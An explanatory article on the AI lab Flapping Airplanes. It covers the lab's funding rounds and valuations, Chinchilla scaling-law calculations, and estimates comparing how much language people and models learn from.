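# Flapping Airplanes and the bet on data-efficient AI

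## What is Flapping Airplanes trying to do?

Flapping Airplanes is an AI research lab in San Francisco. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith started it in late 2025 to find ways to train AI models on far less data than current models need. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, and it has no product on sale, as Stanciuc reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). Ben Spector had been a doctoral student at Stanford and a founder of Prod, a start-up incubator. Asher has a Stanford doctorate in statistics, and Smith worked for three years at the brain-implant company Neuralink while at university.

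The founders start from an estimate that a person learns from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than a language model does. On the company's website, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*, they describe a world in which models think at a human level "without ingesting half the internet".

Smith and Asher Spector made a practical case for data efficiency on the talk show TBPN on January 28, 2026, arguing that it would help with work for which far less data exists than the internet provides. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), an automated summary of the interview, Spector described companies whose AI vendors want more training data and whose internal teams are disappointed with the results. Robotics, scientific discovery and trading have the same shortage of data. Smith added that a million-fold gain in data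 efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt a model to a specialist field. That holds only if data is the whole cost, but a firm that adapts a model also pays for computing power, engineers and checking the output.

AI researchers have long cited airplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, as proof that engineers can match nature without copying it. The name Flapping Airplanes restores a feature of birds that airplanes leave out. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn of the investor Sequoia Capital calls it "a nod to a more biological notion of machine intelligence". *Taking Flight*, an announcement by another investor, Index Ventures, calls the name "both a metaphor and a cultural signal" of the founders' willingness to question assumptions and look for ideas outside the usual places. The company's own explanation, as IQ.wiki reports it, is mostly about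 hiring. It says the name "embodies our culture" and that the founders want researchers who think in "out-of-distribution ways" ("out-of-distribution" is machine-learning jargon for inputs unlike anything in the training data).

Biology provides evidence that learning from little data is possible, and perhaps some hints about how, but Flapping Airplanes is not committed to imitating the brain. Index Ventures stresses the company's freedom to pursue radical ideas without a fixed technical path from the first day.

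### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's predictions are random too.

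Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token throughout a very large collection of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. Later stages turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant.

In each small step of training, the computer draws a batch of text and has the model predict each next token. It scores the predictions with a loss function, whose value training tries to reduce. For language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69. At a probability of one tenth it is 2.30, and at a probability of one it is zero.

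The computer then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a parameter θ becomes θ − η × ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. A long training run repeats this process, called gradient descent, hundreds of thousands of times on fresh batches.

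### What more data buys

How fast the loss falls as the data grows is an empirical matter, and the standard answer comes from Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the losses. It goes by the name of the Chinchilla scaling law, after the larger model that they then built to test their conclusions:

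L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size. The third, which Flapping Airplanes focuses on, is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

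Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the second term comes to 0.083, and it stays there however much text the model reads. The data term shrinks slowly:

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | – |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 1.908 | 0.029 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.111 | 1.884 | 0.024 |
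| 11.2 trillion | 0.091 | 1.865 | 0.020 |

Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, whatever the starting amount. The first doubling, which takes another 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore cuts the total loss by about 1.5%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much.

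Hundredths of a point of loss matter in practice. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its loss is about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A laboratory can therefore have good reason to pay for another doubling of its training data, but each doubling needs twice as much new text as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

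The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and got a noticeably different fit, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their constants, the first doubling in the table lowers the loss by only 0.017, but returns still diminish.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where D now counts every token the model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Chinchilla's training therefore took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Gopher was four times the size but trained on about a fifth of the text, which took 5.0 × 10^23 operations,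 close enough to Chinchilla's total for a fair comparison.

### What "data-efficient" means

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A new method's data efficiency relative to a baseline is the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach a chosen loss, divided by the number the new method needs to reach the same loss. If a new method matched Chinchilla's loss after training on 1.4 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, its data efficiency relative to Chinchilla would be 1,000.

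The ratio means little unless the baseline and the target are specified. Suppose the baseline is a model fixed at 70 billion parameters. Under the original formula, its loss can never fall below about 1.773, however much text it is trained on, and reaching 1.80 would take about 920 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore make the ratio as large as they liked by choosing a target close enough to that limit. A fair comparison lets the baseline use a model of a sensible size for the target.

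Loss on general text is also only one measure of performance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner needs in a given domain before it can operate there fluently. This is closer to what a robotics company would pay for. The two measures can differ because a model trained on trillions of tokens may learn a new task from a few examples. Its sample efficiency on that task then depends on whether you count the earlier training data. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data.

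Greater data efficiency doesn't necessarily make a model cheaper to train or run. Suppose a method reads a tenth of the text ten times over and reaches the same loss as the baseline with a model of the same size. It is ten times as data-efficient, but its compute efficiency (how few operations it needs to reach that loss) is unchanged, because 6 × N × D counts every pass. Energy use also depends on the hardware, since a better chip can halve the electricity needed for the same operations. Running the finished model takes about 2 × N operations per token, which grows with the size of the model and has no direct link to how much text it read in training.

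Flapping Airplanes now works on more than one of these. When Sequoia announced its investment, Cahn wrote that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck to further scaling. By October 2026, Asher Spector was describing the thesis more broadly. He told Bloomberg that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply", as Stanciuc reports. He said that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be very valuable, and Smith told Bloomberg that the laboratory's engineers are building a replacement for the software that Nvidia's graphics chips run on. This work may well be worthwhile, but it would not change the amount of data a model needs.

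Making models more data-efficient could make them more expensive to run. In the January interview, as paraphrased by TBPN Digest, Smith suspected that data-efficient models might be no smaller than today's and could well be larger, and he would not promise that they would be cheaper to run. He pointed to the brain, which he said uses more computation per token than current models do. Rough estimates support this. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with plausible values from 10^13 to 10^17. People speak at about three tokens a second, so the middle figure is about 300 trillion operations per token. A model of Chinchilla's size uses 140 billion. The comparison is loose because the brain also handles sight, balance and breathing during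 speech, but a gap would remain even if much of the brain's computation went to those other tasks.

The Chinchilla formula allows a mild version of the trade Smith described. Halving the training text to 700 billion tokens while keeping the loss at 1.937 requires the model to grow from 70 billion to about 345 billion parameters. Training then takes about two and a half times as many operations, and each token the finished model produces takes about five times as many. Even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens to reach that loss, which is 4.4 times less than the original amount (about 7 times less with the refitted constants). Bigger models on the same curve therefore cannot provide a gain of a thousand-fold or more, so the founders need a training method that follows a different curve.

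## Who paid for it, and why with no product?

On January 28, 2026, Flapping Airplanes announced its first funding of $180 million, at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. According to TBPN Digest, the company was two months old, had 11 people and planned to spend most of the money on computing power. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a notice from Spector's old university department, lists four of the investors: GV (formerly Google Ventures, the venture fund of Google's parent, Alphabet), Sequoia Capital, Index Ventures and Menlo Ventures.

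This was a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. Usually one or two lead investors negotiate the price and others join on the same terms. The investors give different accounts of who led this one. According to GV's *Better Wings*, GV and Sequoia co-led, and Index Ventures and Menlo participated. Index says it co-led with GV and Sequoia. GV refers to "initial funding rounds" in the plural, so both accounts could be right if the money came in stages and Index co-led only a later one.

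At $1 million a year each, salaries for eleven people would take 16 years to use up $180 million. Training experiments cost much more. A run the size of Chinchilla's, at 5.9 × 10^23 operations, takes about 410,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, if the chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, renting the chip for that long would cost about $1 million, so $100 million would pay for roughly a hundred such runs. The largest laboratories spend far more, but a hundred runs is enough to try many ideas at a scale where researchers know well how ordinary training performs.

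### The founders and the people they hire

Cahn opened Sequoia's January announcement by writing that some founders are so good that he wants to back them whatever they are working on, and Index opened its own by writing that with some entrepreneurs it doesn't matter what they are building. Such announcements are advertisements and normally flatter founders, but Index's account of how it came to invest fits the claim. Mark Xu, an Index partner, had known Asher since Asher was a student at Harvard, and knew Ben through the incubator Prod. When Asher mentioned on a walk that the brothers were finally thinking of starting something, Xu texted a colleague that he could "physically feel" his excitement. In this account, Xu's conviction about the founders came before any particular theory of machine learning.

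Prod is a large part of Ben Spector's reputation. Companies that passed through it include Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, the chip designer Etched, and Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. GV puts the combined valuation of Prod's companies at more than $50 billion. Their success is better evidence of his eye for people than of his research ability, since other founders built them. He trained as a researcher at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré. His brother Asher is a statistician and a former North American debate champion. Smith held a Thiel fellowship, which pays young people to work on their own projects outside university. Ben, who is chief executive, was 25 when Flapping Airplanes launched, and Asher was 26.

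Cahn calls the company the "young person's AGI lab". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. The founders look for people who would once have started a doctorate or joined a quantitative trading firm, rather than bidding for famous AI researchers. Cahn says this policy rests on the beliefs that young people have always made the breakthroughs in fundamental science and that anyone smart and ambitious can learn to do AI research. His example for the first is Einstein, who was 26 in his "miracle year" of 1905.

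Einstein is a single case, picked because he succeeded, and it would be easy to list great discoveries by older scientists. Smith made a better argument in the January interview when he said that the large laboratories fight over the few people with experience of training trillion-parameter models, and that his company stays out of that fight. A small laboratory looking for a different training method needs that experience less than the large ones do, and would overpay for it. But experienced researchers also know which ideas have failed and why, which a team of newcomers may spend months rediscovering.

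The investors differ on how young the team is. GV describes high-school prodigies, math olympians and researchers "who have not yet been indoctrinated into the dogma of scale", meaning the belief that bigger models and more data are enough. Index describes a mix of world-class researchers and exceptional young talent, and Smith also said the company was hiring both. By January, Cahn had met everyone the company had hired and nearly every candidate it had interviewed, which is unusually close involvement for an investor.

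Cahn also worries that AI companies are emptying doctoral programs by hiring their students to work on scaling, which could delay the discoveries that AGI needs. He presents Flapping Airplanes as a remedy that offers the independence and long horizons of a doctorate, with pay closer to that of a large technology company. But a company that recruits people who would otherwise have started doctorates also takes them from those programs, and companies usually publish less of what they find than universities do.

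### Why customers can wait

Smith told TBPN that the company was not working with any customers, although it could have looked for them right away among the data-starved companies that Asher Spector described in January. He said that revenue makes a company concentrate on delivering to its customers, which takes energy from basic research. The company planned to publish research as it went and look for a market later.

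The reasoning is sound for the kind of research the founders plan. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, that research includes new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. A customer whose robot keeps dropping parts wants it fixed this quarter, and the quickest fix is nearly always to collect more examples and train an existing model on them. A laboratory with a dozen such customers would soon be doing consulting work instead of this research.

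Delaying a product, though, also delays a test that is hard to game, which is whether a new method works for customers who are short of data. Until then, the company chooses its own benchmarks and baselines, and a ratio of data efficiency depends heavily on both. It also needs its investors to remain patient.

Cahn justifies that patience by distinguishing two "coherent motives" for working on AI. The profit motive suits companies that build applications on existing models. He thinks businesses use far less of today's AI than they could, which leaves those companies a lot of profit to make. The AGI motive is to make machines more intelligent, and he calls Flapping Airplanes "a pure play in that direction". He expects such research to take five to ten years, and thinks a research-first company should make many bets that will each probably fail.

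Sequoia must still care about profit, because a venture fund invests other people's money and has to return it with a gain, usually within about ten years. Cahn writes that progress toward AGI is likely to be extremely valuable. His two motives therefore differ mainly in when the money comes and how uncertain it is, and a founder with the AGI motive still has to find something to sell before the investors' funds close.

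### The October round

Nine months later the company announced a $1 billion Series A, the round that normally follows a seed. Index and Lux Capital led it, and Stanciuc notes that Index had raised $2 billion in August to back more AI firms. EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) attributes the amount raised and the lead investors to the company, and the $6 billion valuation to Bloomberg. Sequoia, GV and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins also took part. Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) adds Nvidia and the investment firms Valor and Atreides Management.

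Shaw (2026), in *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion at $6 Billion Valuation*, reports that Xu joined the board and quotes Index's description of the company as "a couple of dozen people" working together in San Francisco. If that means 24 people, the valuation is $250 million per person.

By then the pitch covered scarce chips as well as scarce data. Index Ventures gave its October announcement the broad title *Toward More Efficient AI*, and Asher Spector told Bloomberg that the most successful company would be the one that could "squeeze the most out of the inputs". Brandon Reeves of Lux spoke similarly of "getting more out of what we have". Some press coverage left out the original idea of learning from less data. EconoTimes, for example, described the company as a developer of software that coordinates work across graphics chips.

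The likely customers also changed. In January they were firms with too little data to train a good model. In October, according to Stanciuc, Spector said the company eventually planned to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies to use. Companies with the largest chip bills would gain most from that. Each year, one that spends $10 billion on chips would gain up to $1 billion from a 10% improvement, the example Spector gave, and might pay a good share of that for the software. The laboratory would compete with Nvidia, which constantly improves its own software, and with engineers at the largest AI companies who do the same work.

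The two aims can help each other. Standard chip software is designed for standard training methods, so an unusual method may run slowly on it. A lab that writes its own software can test more ideas for the same money. Of the two, the software is also closer to being a product, so an investor who doubted the whole thesis about data could still see a business in it.

Nvidia's investment could reduce its own chip sales. The laboratory's software is supposed to make better use of Nvidia's chips, and a customer who gets 10% more from each chip could buy fewer of them. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, suggests that Nvidia invested because cheaper training would bring in more buyers. Nvidia also has a simpler reason to invest. A laboratory that spends most of its money on computing will probably return part of the investment by buying Nvidia's chips or renting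 them from companies that bought them.

### What the prices imply

Bipsiq gives the $6 billion valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the $1 billion that investors had just put in. On that basis, the company was worth $5 billion before the investment (its pre-money valuation), and the new money bought 16.7% of it. If January's $1.5 billion valuation was also post-money, the seed investors' $180 million bought 12%.

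News reports said that the valuation quadrupled, which is true of the company as a whole. The seed investors did less well, because $1 billion of the new valuation is simply the cash that the new investors brought. What matters to an earlier investor is the price of a share, which rises by

(new post-money valuation − new money) / old post-money valuation = (6 − 1) / 1.5 = 3.33

Calculating from the seed investors' stake gives the same answer. Their 12% fell to 10% when the company issued new shares in October. At a $6 billion valuation, that 10% was worth $600 million, or 3.33 times what they paid. Any shares the company created for its staff between the two rounds would reduce the gain slightly. If January's valuation excluded the new money, the gain falls to about threefold. The seed investors quadrupled their money only if January's valuation included the new money and October's did not.

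The gain exists only on paper. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Index helped set the October price when it already owned shares bought in January. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. A headline valuation prices every share as if it carried that protection, so it tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for.

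Whether $6 billion is too much depends on how likely the company is to succeed and how much it would then be worth. In the simplest case it either succeeds or becomes worthless. Series A investors who own a sixth of it break even on average if

chance of success × value if successful × 1/6 = $1 billion

so the value they need is $6 billion divided by the chance of success. For the seed investors, who paid $180 million for what is now 10%, it is $1.8 billion divided by the chance. Breaking even is a low bar for money locked up for years, and later rounds will shrink everyone's share. The last column of the table therefore gives the value at which Series A investors would earn an average of 20% a year over seven years, if later rounds cut their share by 40%.

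| Chance of success | Seed investors break even | Series A investors break even | Series A investors earn 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9 billion | $30 billion | $179 billion |
| 10% | $18 billion | $60 billion | $358 billion |
| 5% | $36 billion | $120 billion | $717 billion |
| 1% | $180 billion | $600 billion | $3.6 trillion |

At a 10% chance of success, Flapping Airplanes must become worth more than GV's $50 billion figure for all of Prod's companies combined for the Series A investors to break even on average. For them to earn a normal venture return, it must become one of the world's larger companies. A method that really cut the need for data a thousand-fold could plausibly be worth that much, if the company kept others from copying it.

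The investors also might not lose everything if the company fails. Suppose it closes with half of the $1 billion unspent, and the Series A investors have first claim on that money. At a 10% chance of success, the value the company must reach for them to break even falls from $60 billion to $33 billion. The chip software could have a larger effect. If there is a 40% chance that the company becomes a $10 billion software business, in addition to the 10% chance of a breakthrough, the breakthrough has to be worth only $20 billion for the Series A investors to break even. These probabilities are invented, but in general a second, more ordinary way to make money lets investors pay far more for a small chance of a breakthrough.

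The price is therefore weak evidence that the founders are right about data. An investor could expect the research to fail nine times out of ten and still buy at $6 billion. Some of the investors also backed the established AI laboratories. GV writes that their presence "tells you everything you need to know", and takes it as a sign that newcomers can still win big. Their investment could equally be a hedge. A fund with a large stake in a company whose advantage is its huge computing clusters would lose heavily if someone made those clusters unnecessary, and a small stake in the challenger is cheap insurance against that loss.

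### Doubts about laboratories with nothing to sell

The Wall Street Journal included Flapping Airplanes in a February 2026 report headlined *These Billion-Dollar AI Startups Have No Products, No Revenue and Eager Investors*. Harvard Statistics posted congratulations to Asher Spector on being mentioned.

The October round drew the same complaint. Shaw wrote that investors had "priced the promise before the proof", and that nothing public explained which achievement had justified $6 billion. The investors may have seen results that outsiders have not. But the valuation could also have risen without any results, because investors were bidding up the whole category of neolabs, the press's name for new AI companies that do research for years before they sell a product. Rojas cites one count of more than 40 neolabs, which had raised over $40 billion since 2024, and another of 29, which had raised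 $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in one study sold anything. On either count the average neolab had raised about $1 billion or a little less, so Flapping Airplanes' $1.18 billion is fairly ordinary for a neolab. Compared with start-ups in general, the October round was exceptional, in the top 1% of 3,497 comparable early-stage rounds in the United States, according to data from the research firm Dealroom.

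Rojas argues that investors in neolabs pay for particular researchers, and that a small team from a major AI laboratory can now raise money on its reputation and a technical thesis. Flapping Airplanes only partly fits this description, because its founders did not come from a major AI laboratory. Instead, they had Prod and investors who already knew them. To a sceptic, this makes the investment look worse, because a researcher who has trained a leading model has at least done similar work.

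He also points out that the risk extends to data centers. The neolabs raise money to rent computing power, and the companies that rent it to them spend billions on data centers partly because they expect that demand. If the research stalls, investors stop funding the neolabs, the neolabs stop renting, and the data centers lose customers. Even if Flapping Airplanes succeeds, its work could reduce the computing that everyone else needs, though demand might still grow as people find more uses for cheaper AI.

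None of this shows that it is a mistake to fund research before there is a product, since a university department could not easily spend $100 million on training runs. The complaint is stronger when applied to the price. Investors who pay $6 billion for a company with no revenue have little evidence to show them whether they are wrong. A company with customers can judge its work by its sales every month, whereas a research laboratory can miss its aims for years and still describe its work as promising. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported $32 billion valuation although, according to Rojas, it had released no research or product since its launch in 2024.

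Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also raised money before it had anything to sell. Its $2 billion seed round, at a $12 billion valuation, was 11 times the size of Flapping Airplanes' seed round and twice the size of Flapping Airplanes' Series A. If that valuation and Flapping Airplanes' October valuation are both post-money, investors bought a sixth of each company. Unlike Flapping Airplanes, Thinking Machines has since launched a service for customizing AI models, called Tinker, and a model of its own, called Inkling. Rojas cites a report that its annualized sales had passed $100 million by September 2026.

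That is quick progress for a neolab, though a year of sales at that rate is less than 1% of the $12 billion valuation. It is also a limited precedent for Flapping Airplanes. Tinker helps customers adapt existing models with training methods that already work, so Thinking Machines could start selling it without a scientific breakthrough. Flapping Airplanes could also sell its chip software without one, but it would need a breakthrough before it could sell models that learn from a thousandth of the data.

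## Do people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than AI models?

Flapping Airplanes gives this range on its website, where it writes that people are "100,000x-1,000,000x more sample efficient than existing models" (as quoted by IQ.wiki). In support, the company says that a person sees a "few billion text tokens by adulthood". It has set up an email address for people who disagree.

That range describes the gap between people and current models. The founders and their investors have used other figures too, some of them for an improvement they hope for. According to TBPN Digest, Smith put the gap at thousands of times for learning a new task. He used a million-fold gain as a hypothetical, to show what it would do for customers. Index Ventures wrote only that models could be "orders of magnitude more data-efficient". The differences matter because, by the company's own estimate,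 models that became a thousand times more data-efficient would still be 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than people.

The idea is older than the company. Cahn credits Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with AI researchers for drawing attention to how inefficient models are. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, a 2023 paper by the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, found that models receive roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times more language than people do.

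### How much models read

The companies with the strongest closed models keep their token counts secret, so the best figures come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Alibaba used 36 trillion, in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's researchers used another model to extract text from PDF documents, which helped add trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of DeepSeek's two new models and 32 trillion for the smaller.

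Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, also says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. He cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, the ratio of models' training data to people's would quadruple every year, even if neither changed in its ability to learn. Recent open-weight models suggest slower growth, since DeepSeek's token count for 2026 is slightly below Alibaba's for 2025.

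### How much people hear and read

The most direct evidence of how much language children hear comes from recordings. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) gave small recorders to young children in 329 American families and used software to count the words adults spoke around them. The children heard an average of roughly 12,000 words in a 12-hour day, or 4.4 million a year. At that rate, a child would hear about 57 million words by age 13. The recordings stop at age four, so the later years are extrapolated, and the count includes words adults spoke to each other.

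The organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized collections of text, started from the same recordings. They took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to 100 million for their larger dataset.

Frank gives wider bounds. A child in a very talkative home hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech about 100,000. By age 20, the first has heard about 200 million words and the second about 30 million. If the first also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years, the total rises to about 400 million.

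The table converts words to tokens at the usual rate, as Frank does on his blog, Babies Learning Language. It then divides the training text of two models by each person's total. The last row uses three billion for the company's "few billion".

| Person | Words | Tokens | Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 40 million | 390,000 | 900,000 |
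| Age 13, average in home recordings | 57 million | 76 million | 200,000 | 470,000 |
| Early teens, BabyLM's figure | 100 million | 133 million | 120,000 | 270,000 |
| Age 20, much speech, no reading | 200 million | 267 million | 58,000 | 135,000 |
| Age 20, much speech, heavy reader | 400 million | 533 million | 29,000 | 68,000 |
| Adult, company's figure | 2.25 billion | 3 billion | 5,200 | 12,000 |

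Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens are a little over 100,000 times BabyLM's 100 million words, which supports the lower end of the company's range. The upper end is harder to support. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are a million times a person's total only if that person has encountered 36 million tokens, or 27 million words. Few people would compare Qwen3 with someone that young, since an average child in the home recordings would pass 27 million words at about six years old.

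For a heavy reader, the gap is smaller than 100,000 times. Someone who grew up in a talkative home and then read for four hours a day for 15 years, at 250 words a minute, would have heard or read about 700 million tokens by age 20. Qwen3 was trained on about 51,000 times as much.

The company's figure of three billion tokens for people doesn't produce the ratio it claims, since even Qwen3 was trained on only 12,000 times as much. The company probably meant the figure as a ceiling, because its profile in Startups Gallery, a directory of start-ups, describes people as seeing "at most a few billion" tokens. That ceiling is very safe, since reading three billion tokens at 250 words a minute takes 150,000 hours, and a 20-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000.

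Other published ratios also depend on which end of a range the writer picked. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood and calls the difference between that and a frontier model's training data "close to a million fold". That requires a model trained on nearly 200 trillion tokens, toward the top of his range for frontier models. Compared with Qwen3's training data, his figure for a person gives a ratio of 180,000. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives a lower ratio, saying that language models read 1,000 times more words than an average 13-year-old has experienced. It assumes a training set of just over a trillion words, which implies that the 13-year-old has heard about a billion. With BabyLM's figure of 100 million, the ratio is 10,000.

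### Using more data and needing more data

These figures all compare how much data each learner used, but data efficiency depends on how much each one needs, and the two amounts often differ.

Chinchilla, released in 2022, trained on about 10,000 times as many words as BabyLM's 13-year-old had encountered. For Qwen3, the ratio is 270,000. It grew 26-fold in three years because companies kept adding text, which kept improving their models, not because training methods became 26 times worse. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, so the one with 0.6 billion parameters has the same ratio as the largest, although the largest is far more capable.

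Part of the extra text gives models knowledge that no person has. Nobody speaks 119 languages, and hardly anyone can write a dozen programming languages and also answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry. A person would also have to read much more than 133 million tokens to learn all of that.

Because extra training data brings diminishing returns, the ratio depends heavily on which model matches a 13-year-old's command of language. If the matching model's data term in the Chinchilla formula is twice as large as Qwen3's, it needs only about a twelfth of the text, and the ratio falls from 270,000 to about 23,000. If the data term is four times as large, the ratio falls to about 1,900. No one knows which ratio is right, because no one has a way to place a 13-year-old on the Chinchilla curve.

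The loss that pretraining optimizes can't be used to calculate how much less data people need, because people never reach a modern model's level on it. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text, and found them consistently worse at it than even a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Next-token prediction is a strange task for a person, and hardly anybody wants a model for that alone, but the result means that any claim about human data efficiency has to rest on some other test.

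Frank raises the same problem from the perspective of child psychology. Researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems, but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He suspects that some of the apparent gap comes from this difference, and wants models and children to take the same tests. A few such tests exist, including MEWL, a set of word-learning tasks, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which covers social understanding. Most experiments with children use pictures, objects or people as well as words, which makes them hard to give to a model that only accepts text.

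He still expects a gap to remain once the tests are fair, because adults can pass most of the evaluations that researchers give to language models, despite having encountered far less language. The argument is good, but it compares a single model that takes every evaluation with different adults who pass different ones.

### Grammar from a child's worth of text

Researchers have come closest to a fair comparison on grammar. The usual test is BLiMP, published by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2020, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. A pair might be "the dogs near the gate are barking" and "the dogs near the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time.

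OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned from several billion words of web text, scored just over 80% on this test. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel reached 86% with a model trained on 100 million words, and 81% with one trained on 10 million. The model trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, came within three points of an adult's score, so the ratio of 100,000 doesn't hold for grammar.

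There are two reasons not to call the gap closed. First, BabyLM models train on the same text many times. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), a study of multilingual training, uses a fairly typical set-up in which a model of about 110 million parameters makes ten passes over 100 million tokens, so it processes a billion tokens in total. Second, the text is in some ways easier to learn from than what a child hears, since it includes books and encyclopedia articles as well as transcribed conversation. Frank notes that the main archive of transcribed speech with children is too small on its own to train a language model.

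The other reason is that recognizing a grammatical sentence is a small part of knowing a language. Charpentier and Samuel's 100-million-word model scored only 58% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world on which guessing scores 50% and people are nearly always right. In 2023, Frank judged that models trained on human-like amounts of data could at best produce incoherent text, much like a phone's autocomplete. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* goes further and argues that the technique behind language models is "fundamentally incompatible" with learning language from only millions of tokens. The BLiMP scores are evidence against that claim for grammar, but nothing in the BabyLM results contradicts it for holding a sensible conversation.

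Training the 110-million-parameter model takes about 6.6 × 10^17 operations. An H100 running at the speed assumed earlier for Chinchilla would finish in under half an hour, at a cost of about a dollar. A laboratory can therefore try thousands of new training methods on a child's worth of text. It is harder to know whether a method that helps with grammar would also help with everything else.

### The gap for other skills

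Other skills allow only rough comparisons, but they show how much the ratio moves when the performance on each side is at least similar.

| Skill | Person's experience | Model's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing grammatical sentences | 133 million tokens | About the same, read many times | About 1, or 10 and up counting repeats |
| General-knowledge exam | 267 to 533 million tokens | 500 billion tokens | 900 to 1,900 |
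| Grasping a new task from a description | 8 to 80 million tokens | 500 billion tokens | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Driving | 16 years of life and 20 hours of practice | Data from test and customer cars | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The exam is MMLU, on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, people without specialist training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3, whose training set Frank puts at 500 billion tokens, scored 43.9%. Because GPT-3 outscored the people without specialist training, a ratio of 900 to 1,900 is more likely to be too high than too low for ordinary adults. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists answering questions in their own fields would score about 90%, far above GPT-3's score.

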